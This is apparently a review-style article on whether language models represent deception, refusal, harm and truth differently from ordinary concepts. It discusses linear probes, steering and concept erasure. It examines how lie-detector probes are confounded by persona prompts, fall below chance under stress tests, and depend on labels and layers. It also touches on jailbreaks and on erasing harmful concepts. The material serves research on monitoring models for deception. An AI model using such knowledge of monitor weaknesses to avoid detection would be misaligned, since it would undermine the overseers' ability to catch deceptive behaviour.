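# Are safety-relevant concepts such as deception represented differently from ordinary concepts in language models?

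## What is being compared and how it is measured

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. In large language models, the networks behind chatbots, much of this research looks for internal patterns that represent concepts, such as a text being in French, a film review being favourable, or an answer being a lie. A detector that reads a model's internal state could in principle flag a deceptive answer even when the text seems fine, and several research groups have built such detectors.

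Much of the confidence in these methods comes from their success with ordinary concepts such as gender, tense and language. It is reasonable to extend that confidence to deception only if models represent deception in roughly the same way as ordinary concepts. This is hard to check because most studies test only one of the two kinds of concept.

### Activations, probes and interventions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for every token, which is a list of usually thousands of numbers. This vector is called the token's activation. In the transformer design behind nearly all current models, each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. The running sum is called the residual stream, and a final step turns it into probabilities for the next token.

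An activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a vector in that space along which a concept is thought to vary, so that texts with more of the concept lie further along it. The simplest detector is a linear probe, a classifier that scores an activation h by a weighted sum of its coordinates, w·h, and compares the score with a threshold. Researchers get the weights w in two main ways. Logistic regression fits them to labelled examples to find the boundary that best separates the two classes. The difference of means requires no fitting and is the average activation with the concept minus the average activation without it. When the examples come in matched pairs, the subtraction cancels whatever the two members of each pair share.

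Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score negative examples above positive ones.

A probe only reads a model's activations, so experimenters have to intervene on a direction to find out whether the model relies on it. Steering adds the direction to the activations while the model generates text. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as replacing an activation A with A + εc, where c is the direction and ε sets the strength. Ablation removes the part of the activations that lies along the direction, to test whether the behaviour persists without it.

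Adding a vector and projecting it out test different claims. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point to a refusal study by Arditi and colleagues that used one difference-of-means vector for both operations. The effect of adding the vector depended on its length, while the effect of projecting it out depended only on the line it lies on. Both interventions worked, and Arditi and colleagues reported both as evidence for a single refusal direction.

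Unlike these methods, which all start from a concept the researcher has chosen, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the activations. It is a second network, trained to express each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Somebody, often another model, then looks at the texts that activate a feature and gives it a label. One such study found a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and strengthening it pushed the model's writing towards the bridge. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists deception and sycophancy among the other labels from that study, so the same method found both ordinary and safety-relevant concepts in the same model.

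### The linear representation hypothesis

Nearly all of this work relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode high-level concepts as directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three senses of it. In the subspace sense, the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman", so meanings compose by addition. In the measurement sense, a linear probe can read the concept. In the intervention sense, adding a vector changes the concept without changing unrelated ones.

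One line of algebra shows why the first two senses go together. The final layer gives each context x a vector λ(x) and each word y a vector γ(y), and makes the probability of y proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). If the difference vectors of all such pairs point the same way, one direction can be used to measure gender for every pair. Park, Choe and Veitch proved that the intervention sense joins the other two when angles are measured so that concepts that vary independently, such as gender and language, are perpendicular.

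"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tests 27 concepts on Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, including verb forms, plurals, capital cities and translations. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the word pairs for that concept shared a direction. When the model was given the opening "Long live the", a modest shift in its internal representation along the male-to-female direction made "queen" the most likely next word.

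This result falls short of a deception detector in two ways. None of the 27 concepts is safety-relevant, and the theory covers only the last layer, whereas Lee and colleagues report that linear probes and steering tend to work best in the middle layers, for reasons nobody has yet explained. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being about an animal, but according to Lee and colleagues this extension also applies only to the last layer.

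The hypothesis is also imprecise as a general claim. Its strong version, that models represent every concept linearly, has known counterexamples, such as the circle in which some models arrange the days of the week, while its weak version, that models represent some concepts linearly, is almost impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues want researchers to specify the model, layer, concept and dataset for each claim, and to state whether it concerns information a probe can extract or information the model uses. Their best example is a small model trained on the moves of the board game Othello. Linear probes reached 62 to 75 percent accuracy when they classified discs as black or white, and 99 percent when they classified the same discs as "mine" or "yours". The second description matched the model's representation better, and "deception" may likewise be a poor match for whatever the model represents.

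*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes storing features as directions from recovering them with a linear readout. A concept may therefore have a direction even if a linear probe detects it poorly.

### The two kinds of concept

Safety-relevant concepts are those whose presence bears on whether a model is behaving safely: honesty and deception, refusal, harm, and self-knowledge (what a model represents about itself). Ordinary concepts are topical, grammatical, stylistic or factual ones with no special bearing on safety, such as the subject of a paragraph, the tense of a verb, the sentiment of a review or the day of the week.

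Many safety-relevant concepts describe the speaker's stance or intent, while many ordinary concepts describe the text. Anyone who reads French can tell from the text alone whether a sentence is French, but whether "The meeting is on Tuesday" is a lie depends on what the speaker believes and wants. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. This definition does not mention wording.

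Experiments can keep the text the same and vary only the model's stance. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) used the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a chat, to tell Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that it was either an honest or a deceptive assistant. Both versions then continued with the same unfinished answer, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", and the probes used only those shared tokens. Three of the five probes separated held-out pairs perfectly. The words of the answer cannot explain this result, but either an intention to deceive or a remaining trace of the word "deceptive" from the system prompt could.

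The same doubt applies to a result in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), which attributes 70.6 percent of the variance in deception probes' performance to the choice of system prompt and 2.5 percent to the choice of training data. The paper takes this as a sign that the probes track intent, but they might also be tracking how the instructions are phrased.

The distinction between stance and text does not match the distinction between safety-relevant and ordinary concepts. Harm is largely a property of the request, while refusal is a stance of the model, and *HARC* (2026) finds separate directions for the two that diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Sentiment is a writer's attitude, though it usually shows in the words, and it counts as ordinary because a negative review poses no safety risk. Persona and ethics are harder to classify. A Shakespearean persona is a matter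 of style and a conspiracy theorist persona is a safety problem, though the same sort of prompt produces both. Truth is also a borderline case. Whether a statement is true is a factual matter, unlike whether the speaker is honest, but many lie detectors are trained on the truth of statements in the hope of detecting dishonesty.

### Three measurable questions

"Represented differently" is too vague to test. Three narrower questions can replace it, and each applies equally to deception and to the past tense.

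To test whether a concept is represented linearly, researchers compare the accuracy of a linear probe and a nonlinear probe on the same activations. If the two are equally accurate, a weighted sum of the activations captures the information that the probes can read. If the nonlinear probe is clearly more accurate, some of the information is in a form that no single weighted sum can extract.

A concept's dimensionality is the number of directions needed to represent it. Together these directions form its concept subspace. A linear representation can have more than one dimension. For example, the days of the week form a circle, which needs a plane. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) propose two checks on any candidate subspace. They measure how accurately a classifier can recover the concept from the subspace (retention)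 and from what remains outside it (leakage).

One test used two ordinary concepts, the gender and profession of people in short biographies, with the text model BERT. Logistic regression and LEACE, a method designed for erasing concepts, each found a subspace that retained as much information about the concept as the full space did. However, removing the subspace found by logistic regression left plenty of information about gender. Since different methods can find different good subspaces for the same concept, the number of dimensions counted depends partly on the method. This caution applies equally to refusal, for which some researchers report a concept cone, a set of directions whose positive combinations all have the same effect on behaviour.

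Robustness is whether a direction found in one setting holds in another. For a new dataset, it is measured by transfer, which is how well a probe trained on one kind of data works on a different kind. The same sentences can also be tested in a new context, where even the sign of a direction can change. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) saw this happen to directions for factuality and ethics in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*.

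### A worked example

A toy example with three coordinates shows how a probe can fail on robustness while the representation stays the same. Suppose two honest answers have the activations (2,1,0) and (3,0,1), and two dishonest ones have (0,1,0) and (1,0,1). The honest average is (2.5, 0.5, 0.5) and the dishonest average is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so their difference is (2,0,0). The probe scores each answer by taking the dot product of its activation with this difference, which gives 4 and 6 for the honest answers and 0 and 2 for the dishonest ones. A threshold of 3, halfway between the average scores, classifies all four correctly.

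Now suppose the experimenter had obtained the lies by giving the model a persona prompt, such as an instruction to play a con man, and that this prompt lowers the third coordinate by 2 whatever the model goes on to answer. The dishonest activations become (0,1,−2) and (1,0,−1), and the difference of means becomes (2,0,2). The halfway threshold is now 2. On its own training data the new probe is still perfect. The trouble appears when answer and prompt come apart:

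| Answer | Persona prompt | Activation | Score along (2,0,0), threshold 3 | Score along (2,0,2), threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | no | (2,1,0) | 4 | 4 |
| Honest | no | (3,0,1) | 6 | 8 |
| Dishonest | yes | (0,1,−2) | 0 | −4 |
| Dishonest | yes | (1,0,−1) | 2 | 0 |
| Honest | yes | (2,1,−2) | 4 | 0 (misjudged) |
| Honest | yes | (3,0,−1) | 6 | 4 |
| Dishonest | no | (0,1,0) | 0 | 0 |
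| Dishonest | no | (1,0,1) | 2 | 4 (misjudged) |

An honest answer under the persona prompt scores 0 and is classified as a lie, while a lie without the prompt scores 4 and is classified as honest. On the last four rows alone, the second probe's AUROC is exactly 0.5, the same as guessing.

The persona prompt is a confound, meaning that it occurs alongside the concept in the training data, so a probe may learn it instead of the concept. Honesty was represented in the first coordinate throughout, but someone who saw only the second probe's failures might wrongly conclude that its representation is fragile or tangled. Training the probe on honest and dishonest answers, each with and without the prompt, brings its direction back to (2,0,0).

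Real detectors have this problem. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) placed honest and false answers under the same persona prompt, and some published lie probes fell below chance. Probes for ordinary concepts can have the same problem. Park, Choe and Veitch note that if French texts were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could absorb gender. But French texts about women are easy to collect, while it is much harder to find lies told without an instruction or incentive to lie, or honest answers given despite one.

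### Three possible answers

The two kinds of concept may be represented alike. They come out of the same training and share the same residual stream, and Lee and colleagues' survey lists linear findings for refusal, truthfulness and sycophancy alongside those for gender, plurals and sentiment. This evidence is limited because the findings come from separate studies with different models, layers and datasets. Even when two studies both report a direction, the directions may differ in how much of the concept they capture.

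Alternatively, safety-relevant concepts may be represented differently because they depend on role and intent. A model may have no single internal event that accompanies every deception. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks even if nothing in the program represents "discovered attack", because the search may arrive at each such move separately. They expect simple, reflex-like deception to rely on many unrelated mechanisms, and they leave open whether strategic deception has a common one. Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, could add to the difference because it directly targets refusal and honesty while leaving ordinary concepts such as the past tense mostly unchanged.

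The difference may instead be an artifact of the data and labels. In that case, deception probes look brittle for the same reason the toy probe did, and a probe for formal style would look just as brittle if it were trained on equally lopsided examples. Unlike the explanation based on role and intent, this one predicts that the gap should shrink as researchers match their datasets more closely.

### What a fair comparison has to match

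Abstraction is the easiest thing to get wrong when choosing concepts to compare. Comparing deception with plural nouns, for example, compares a judgement about a speaker with a property of a word ending. Irony, politeness or formality would be better comparisons. Complexity alone can also shift the results. Bajwa and Poesio found that the best layer for reading deception was 12 of 32, compared with 19 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and 20 for whether a situation has high stakes. They attribute this order to how much the probe must combine. Ordinary concepts can also be hard to isolate. In HuBERT, a speech model, Naowarat and colleagues could isolate speech sounds in a compact subspace but not the identity of the speaker, even after raising the number of training speakers from 40 to 1,172.

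Label quality is the condition that studies meet least often. The tense of a verb is rarely in dispute, but Smith and colleagues describe three recurring doubts about labels for deception: whether a false answer was strategic or a trained reflex, whether the model was only playing a character, and whether the prompt had changed what the model takes to be true. Studies settle these doubts in different ways. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) takes its labels for instructed deception from the prompt and its labels for spontaneous deception from a judge model, GPT-4.1 Mini. If a tenth of the test labels are wrong, a flawless detector scores only 90 percent accuracy, and a comparison with a cleanly labelled concept will show a gap caused by the labels rather than the model. It also matters whether the test text is on-policy (written by the tested model), because a falsehood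 pasted into the model's turn may involve no intention to deceive.

Dataset sizes vary widely, even within a single pipeline. Bajwa and Poesio built their deception pairs from 306 facts but used 1,500 examples per class for high stakes, and their test sets range from 54 to 2,984 examples. Comparisons also need to use the same model, since model size changes the scores. They cite earlier work in which one high-stakes probe scored 0.887 on a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.916 on one with 70 billion.

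The last condition is to hold the method constant, which is difficult because the best method can differ between concepts. For sycophancy, Bajwa and Poesio's best detector on new data read only the last token. For high stakes, the last-token probes performed worst. The datasets probably explain this difference, since the sycophantic and candid replies followed a template and differed mainly in their final word. A fair test would therefore run several estimators on each concept and report all the results. Bajwa and Poesio did this for three safety-relevant behaviours, but did not include an ordinary concept as a control. Beaglehole and colleagues applied one method to both kinds of concept, steering models towards dishonesty and harm and also towards programming languages and Shakespearean English, but they scored detection only on hallucination, toxicity, harmful content and truthfulness.

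## Whether linear probes read both kinds of concept equally well

Linear probes score well on both kinds of concept when the training and test examples come from the same source. The scores are often too close to perfect to show which kind is easier to read. Several researchers have therefore looked for signs that safety-relevant concepts are partly nonlinear, but most did not run the same test on an ordinary concept.

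### Scores on ordinary concepts

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) studies two families of small models, GPT-2 and Pythia. The researchers used five methods to fit a sentiment direction to short template film reviews. The methods largely agreed in the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 model. Logistic regression and the difference of means gave directions with a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular.

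They then scored tokens from ordinary web text along each direction, took the most extreme 0.1 percent at either end, and asked GPT-4 whether those tokens were positive or negative. Accuracy ranged from 78 to 89 percent, depending on the method. This test is harder than one on more template reviews, because web text is very different from them. The model also relied on the direction, since ablating it removed 76 percent of the above-chance accuracy on a standard set of one-sentence film reviews.

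Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested concepts that vary continuously. They ran news headlines and the names of places, historical figures and artworks through Llama-2, and trained linear probes to predict coordinates or dates. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in the target that the probe predicts, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. With the 70-billion-parameter model, R² was 0.91 for places around the world, 0.84 for the death years of historical figures and 0.75 for the dates of headlines. It was 0.36 for places within New York City, which they had expected to be lower because most of those places are obscure.

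### Scores on safety-relevant concepts

Truth is the most studied case, although it is only borderline safety-relevant. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, collected simple true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and false counterparts, and reported that models represent the difference along a linear direction. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, used the same family of datasets. On statements about classes of animals, all four types of probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 with Llama-3.1-8B. When they randomized the model's weights, the same probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58. The distinction must therefore come from the model's training, because the probes could not have built it by themselves.

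In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to tell safe prompts from unsafe ones, using 500 examples for each English-language domain. They reported F1, a score out of 1 that penalises both missed detections and false alarms. For Llama-3.2-3B, logistic regression scored 0.99 on finance and 0.98 on law, but 0.80 to 0.83 on social media and 0.75 on ToxiGen, a collection of implicit hate speech. The "single direction" in the title is a separate direction for each domain, so the result does not show that finance fraud and hate speech share a direction.

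The high scores may also be due largely to wording. A probe on BERT-base, which was not trained to refuse requests, scored 0.96 on finance. That probe can only be detecting properties of the prompt, and unsafe finance prompts may use different vocabulary from safe ones.

Ermellino and colleagues present another experiment as evidence that the direction is causal, but it cannot show that the model uses the direction because it did not measure what the model would go on to write. They moved the activations of unsafe prompts backwards along the probe's own weight vector and fed the result to the same probe, which then classified nearly all of them as safe. Moving them along a random direction had almost no effect. Both results follow from how the probe calculates its score. The score is w·x + b, so subtracting α times the unit vector along w lowers it by α times the length of w, and a large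 enough α always brings it below the threshold. A random vector in thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to w, so moving along it barely changes the score.

### Why near-perfect scores cannot settle the question

A high score may reflect what the probe itself has learned instead of what the model represents. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring this with selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task. For part-of-speech tagging, their control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's tag.

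On ELMo, a language model from before BERT, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on real tags and 71.2 percent on the random tags of the control task, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a nonlinear probe, with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5. The MLP's extra 0.1 points on the real tags are therefore poor evidence of nonlinear structure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that a baseline is needed but objects to this one. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag and the task no longer resembles language.

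Control tasks are also hard to apply to truth or deception. A probe can learn random tags for words because the same words recur in the training and test sets. Whole statements do not recur, so if each statement had its own random label, any probe would score at chance on new statements and the control would be uninformative. One substitute is Bao and colleagues' randomised model. Another is to measure how well a classifier can do from the text alone.

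*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison, applying this second baseline to published probes for both kinds of concept. The text-only classifiers used features such as counts of short letter or word sequences, without access to the model's activations.

| What the probe predicts | Measure | Probe | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | R² | 0.91 | 0.61 |
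| Location of places in the United States | R² | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Location of places in New York City | R² | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| A user's age, gender, education or social status | accuracy | 0.94–0.98 | 0.92–0.98 |
| Truth of Spanish–English translations, after training on number comparisons | accuracy | 0.97 | 0.49 |

The probes can be compared by how much of the gap between the text-only score and a perfect score each one closes. This is (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or 77 percent, for world places and (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 94 percent, for truth. The comparison is not quite fair, because R² and accuracy are different measures and only the truth probe was tested on a new dataset. When Garg trained and tested on the same statements, the text alone gave near-chance accuracy for most truth datasets but 0.97 to 0.99 for two sets of number comparisons, so a near-perfect truth probe on those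 two sets shows very little.

Ermellino and colleagues fitted their probes to 500 prompts in a space that has 3,072 dimensions for Llama-3.2-3B. With fewer examples than dimensions, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of its training data. Only the scores on held-out examples are therefore informative, and these are close to the maximum on easy datasets for both safety-relevant and ordinary concepts. Two concepts that both score 1.0 could still differ in how many directions they occupy or how well their probes would work on other datasets.

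### Comparing linear and nonlinear probes

Gurnee and Tegmark compared their linear probes with an MLP of 256 hidden units. Across three models and six datasets, the MLP never improved R² by more than 0.02, and it did worse in about half of the cases. Bao and colleagues included an MLP among their four truth probes. Both it and the linear probes scored 1.0 on the animal statements. In the more capable models, the MLP also performed about as well as the linear probes when the probes were trained on affirmative statements and tested on negated ones.

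Both kinds of concept look linear by this test. The evidence for truth is weaker than it seems, because no other probe can beat a linear probe that already scores 1.0. A more informative comparison would use statements that the linear probe misclassifies.

### Where truth directions break down

Linear probes detect the truth of some statements less well than others. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes at every layer of four models on nine datasets of varying difficulty. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe separated true from false statements of simple facts about cities almost perfectly from layer 4 of 32 onwards. Arithmetic statements such as "37 + 15 = 52" became separable only in much later layers. For statements that required counting how many of five listed cities were in a given country, the AUROC was only about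 0.8, even when training and test data came from the same source. The AUROC was close to 1 with two cities, and most of the drop came when the list grew to three.

The conclusion also depended on the layer. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on simple facts ranked the negated versions almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0, but by the middle layers, probes trained on the same facts handled negation correctly. Tigges and colleagues found a similar change for sentiment. In 27 negated phrases such as "Don't doubt it", the sentiment score of the negated word usually changed sign between the first and tenth layers of GPT-2 small. For both concepts, early layers seem to respond to the wording before the model has taken the "not" into account.

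Instructions had a large effect on the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues compared plain statements with the same statements placed between the question "Is the following correct?" and the cue "Answer:". For simple facts, the truth directions for the two versions were almost perpendicular. When they kept the question but dropped "Answer:", the direction stayed close to the original. One explanation is that a model about to reply represents both the truth of the statement and its upcoming reply, and the probe picks up both.

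Gurnee and Tegmark ran a similar test on ordinary concepts and found that asking for a place's coordinates made little or no difference to R². They measured accuracy and did not compare directions, so their result does not establish a contrast between truth and geography. Truth also stayed linearly readable under the instructions, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed much of the change that Poulis and colleagues found. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) examines the same question for sentiment, using texts that keep the event fixed while varying its polarity and how the text is used. It starts from the premise that a single direction may not fully capture sentiment either.

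Poulis and colleagues did not test an ordinary concept or a nonlinear probe, or check whether the models could answer the harder questions. If a model cannot count the German cities in a list, it does not represent whether the statement is true, so a probe has nothing to find. This probably also explains the low score for New York City. A simple control would be to train a probe to predict the count itself. If that probe failed at the same list length, the difficulty would come from counting rather than from anything specific to truth.

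### Is refusal nonlinear?

The most direct claim that a safety-relevant concept is nonlinear concerns refusal. In *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) took six models' activations for harmful and harmless prompts and reduced them to a few dimensions with three methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) is linear and keeps the directions along which the data vary most. t-SNE and UMAP are nonlinear and are designed to keep neighbouring points together. The results were compared using a clustering score, where 0 means complete overlap and about −1 means very strong separation. The best scores were −0.40 to −0.51 with PCA and −0.65 to −0.89 with UMAP, and the researchers concluded that refusal is nonlinear.

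Hildebrandt and colleagues' conclusion does not follow from their results. PCA keeps the directions with the most variation, which need not be the ones that separate the classes. In Poulis and colleagues' data, the truth direction for one-step arithmetic held about 1 percent of the variance, yet a linear probe along it performed well. A PCA plot could easily miss such a direction. The nonlinear methods tend to draw tight clusters whenever neighbouring points share a label, including when a flat boundary separates the two classes. Hildebrandt and colleagues did not compare a linear classifier with a nonlinear one or apply the three methods to an ordinary concept. Their labels also recorded whether a prompt was harmful, not whether the model refused it.

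Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, propose a much smaller correction to the linear picture. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, so it need not be zero when the activation is zero. They measure refusal in an activation v relative to a reference activation v₀, as r·(v − v₀)/‖r‖², where r is the refusal direction and ‖r‖ its length.

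The difference matters when researchers ablate the direction r. Suppose harmless prompts average 5 along r and harmful ones average 8. Ordinary ablation sets every prompt to 0, far below anything the model normally produces. Marshall and colleagues' method sets the value to 5 to turn refusal off and to 8 to turn it on. They tested it on ten models. In one, a recurrent model rather than a transformer, ordinary ablation produced gibberish, while their method produced fluent answers.

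Any linear probe with an adjustable threshold is already affine, so none of this makes refusal nonlinear for probing purposes. Marshall and colleagues tested only refusal, but their argument doesn't depend on any special property of refusal. An ordinary concept whose typical value is far from zero should need the same correction.

### Can harmful concepts be erased?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, argue that harmful and benign concepts are entangled nonlinearly, so no edit can erase the harmful ones without damaging the benign ones. They observed a nonlinear boundary between benign prompts and jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safety training. They also offer a theorem about edits that make the activations statistically independent of a label such as "harmful". According to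 the theorem, any such edit distorts the activations more than replacing each one with the overall average would, unless the edit turns them all into the same vector.

As stated in 2025, the theorem is false. A counterexample has activations with two coordinates. The first is 0 for benign requests and +1 or −1, equally often, for harmful ones. The second records the topic, which is unrelated to harm. This encoding is nonlinear, since both classes average 0 on the first coordinate and a difference of means cannot detect harm. Still, setting the first coordinate to 0 erases all information about harm and preserves the topic. This distorts the activations less than replacing them all with their average, which would also erase the topic.

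Real models may still entangle harm with useful information so thoroughly that no such edit is possible, but that is an empirical claim that the theorem does not establish. The version accepted at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, retitled *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, still describes clean erasure as infeasible in the general nonlinear case. The paper proposes training models to name any harmful concept in a request before they respond, which made later edits more effective against jailbreaks.

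The theorem covers any label with distinct categories, so even a correct version would apply to French versus English as much as to harmful versus benign. Yang and colleagues tested whether their edits preserved general ability by checking that the edited models could still do mathematics and write code. Those tests don't show whether an ordinary concept would have been easier to erase.

### Abstraction and the width of the model

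Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, suggest that linear separability depends on a model's width, the number of dimensions in each activation. They trained linear probes to distinguish descriptions of pleasant situations from descriptions of unpleasant ones, such as a friend failing to turn up. Accuracy on kinds of emotion absent from the training data was clearly higher in models with more than 2,000 dimensions than in narrower ones. PCA plots of the final layer showed distinct clusters only in models with more than 3,000 dimensions.

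Although the paper is about safety, Teo and colleagues used an ordinary concept, emotion, in this experiment. They chose it because the small models had no safety-trained versions and because they judged emotion to be about as abstract as safety. If they are right about the cause, wide activations help with abstract concepts in general, so matching concepts for abstraction is especially important in narrow models.

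Other results fit this reading. GPT-2 small has a usable sentiment direction despite having only 768 dimensions, but that direction came from openly positive and negative adjectives. Recognising disappointment in a story about a missed meeting takes more inference. BERT-base, which is equally narrow, separates unsafe finance prompts well, but its F1 on implicit hate speech is only about 0.7. For both ordinary and safety-relevant concepts, the narrow model does better when the wording makes the concept explicit than when it has to be inferred.

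However, width itself may not be the cause, because the models Teo and colleagues compared also differed in family, training data and total size. Their theoretical argument, that linear classifiers become more flexible as dimensions increase, applies to every labelling, including Hewitt and Liang's random tags. Bao and colleagues tested two models of equal width, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which both have 4,096 dimensions. Truth probes trained on affirmative statements failed on the negated versions for all six topics in Llama-2-7B but succeeded for four of the six in Llama-3.1-8B. Width can't explain this improvement, and Bao and colleagues point to the newer model's greater general capability.

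## How many dimensions each kind of concept occupies

The number of directions a concept occupies matters because a detector that uses only one will miss whatever the model represents along the others. This number is hard to establish because different methods give very different results for the same concept in the same model, and researchers have rarely applied the same method to both safety-relevant and ordinary concepts.

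### Counting dimensions by erasing them

One way to count a concept's dimensions is to delete directions from the activations until no linear probe can detect the concept. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP; Ravfogel et al., 2020) does this in rounds. Each round trains a linear probe on the activations left by the previous round, then deletes the part of each activation that lies along the probe's weight vector. Linear adversarial concept erasure (RLACE; Ravfogel et al., 2022) needs only one step. The experimenter chooses how many dimensions to delete, and an optimiser searches for the deletion that leaves the best linear probe as close to guessing as possible.

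In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to answer correctness. They gave models questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, each with a correct or incorrect answer, and read the activation at the last token.

| Model | AUROC before erasure | After deleting one RLACE direction | After 32 rounds of INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
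| GPT-2-Large | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.75 |

Taken at face value, the RLACE results imply that correctness occupies one dimension, and the INLP results imply that it occupies more than 32. A two-dimensional example shows how the same activations can produce both results. Suppose correct answers average (1, 1) and incorrect ones average (−1, −1), with normally distributed scatter whose standard deviation is 1 on the first coordinate and 2 on the second. The best linear probe gives more weight to the first coordinate because it is less noisy. Its weights are proportional to (4, 1), and its AUROC is 0.94. Deleting that direction leaves the perpendicular one, (1, −4), along which the two averages still differ, so a new probe has an AUROC of 0.70. But deleting the direction (1, 1), which joins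 the two averages, makes them coincide, and the AUROC of every linear probe drops to 0.5.

The two averages for a yes-or-no label always differ along exactly one line, so, as Cho and colleagues point out, deleting one direction is in theory always enough to hide a binary concept from linear probes. RLACE would therefore count one dimension for both the past tense and deception. INLP overcounts because each probe's weight vector can point away from the line between the averages, so some of the signal remains after every round of deletion. In GPT-2, the probe's AUROC on its own training data fell only from 1.00 to 0.94 after the first deletion.

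Cho and colleagues also counted dimensions with two methods that do not rely on erasure. The first was partial least squares, which finds the directions that vary most closely with the label. They trained probes on increasing numbers of these directions. For all 11 models, AUROC peaked at between two and eight directions and then fell. The peak was a modest 0.02 to 0.07 higher than the AUROC with a single direction, and its location was unstable. For Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA, it came at five directions in the main analysis and twelve in a simpler rerun. On three other question sets, it came at two, three and five. Extra directions give a probe more noise to fit, so the location of the peak probably depends on the number of labelled examples as well as on the model.

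The second was distributed alignment search, which looks for a small subspace where swapping the contents between a correct and an incorrect example flips the prediction. Cho and colleagues consider this the only one of their methods that puts an upper limit on how many dimensions the model uses, and they put that limit at five. But the prediction that had to flip came from a classifier trained on stored activations, not from the language model itself, which weakens the evidence for the limit. In all five models they tested, a single dimension came within about 0.01 of the best AUROC.

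None of this involved an ordinary concept, but the gender experiment on BERT comes close to a control. Deleting the logistic regression direction in that experiment amounts to a first round of INLP, whereas LEACE, which makes the class averages coincide, removed nearly all the information about gender. So the gap between methods also appears for an ordinary concept. Naowarat and colleagues warn that LEACE's guarantee covers only the data used to compute the erasure. On new data from a fine-tuned BERT and from the speech model HuBERT, some information remained after erasure.

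### Ordinary concepts that need several dimensions

A yes-or-no concept can be represented in one dimension, but a concept with many values may need more. The largest count in this literature is for an ordinary concept, speaker identity in HuBERT. Naowarat and colleagues enlarged the speaker subspace in steps up to 700 dimensions. Each enlargement captured more information about speakers the method had not seen before, but also more about speech sounds. Other ordinary concepts occupy few dimensions. Naowarat and colleagues cite work by Hernandez and Andreas in which some linguistic categories could be read from fewer dimensions than there were categories.

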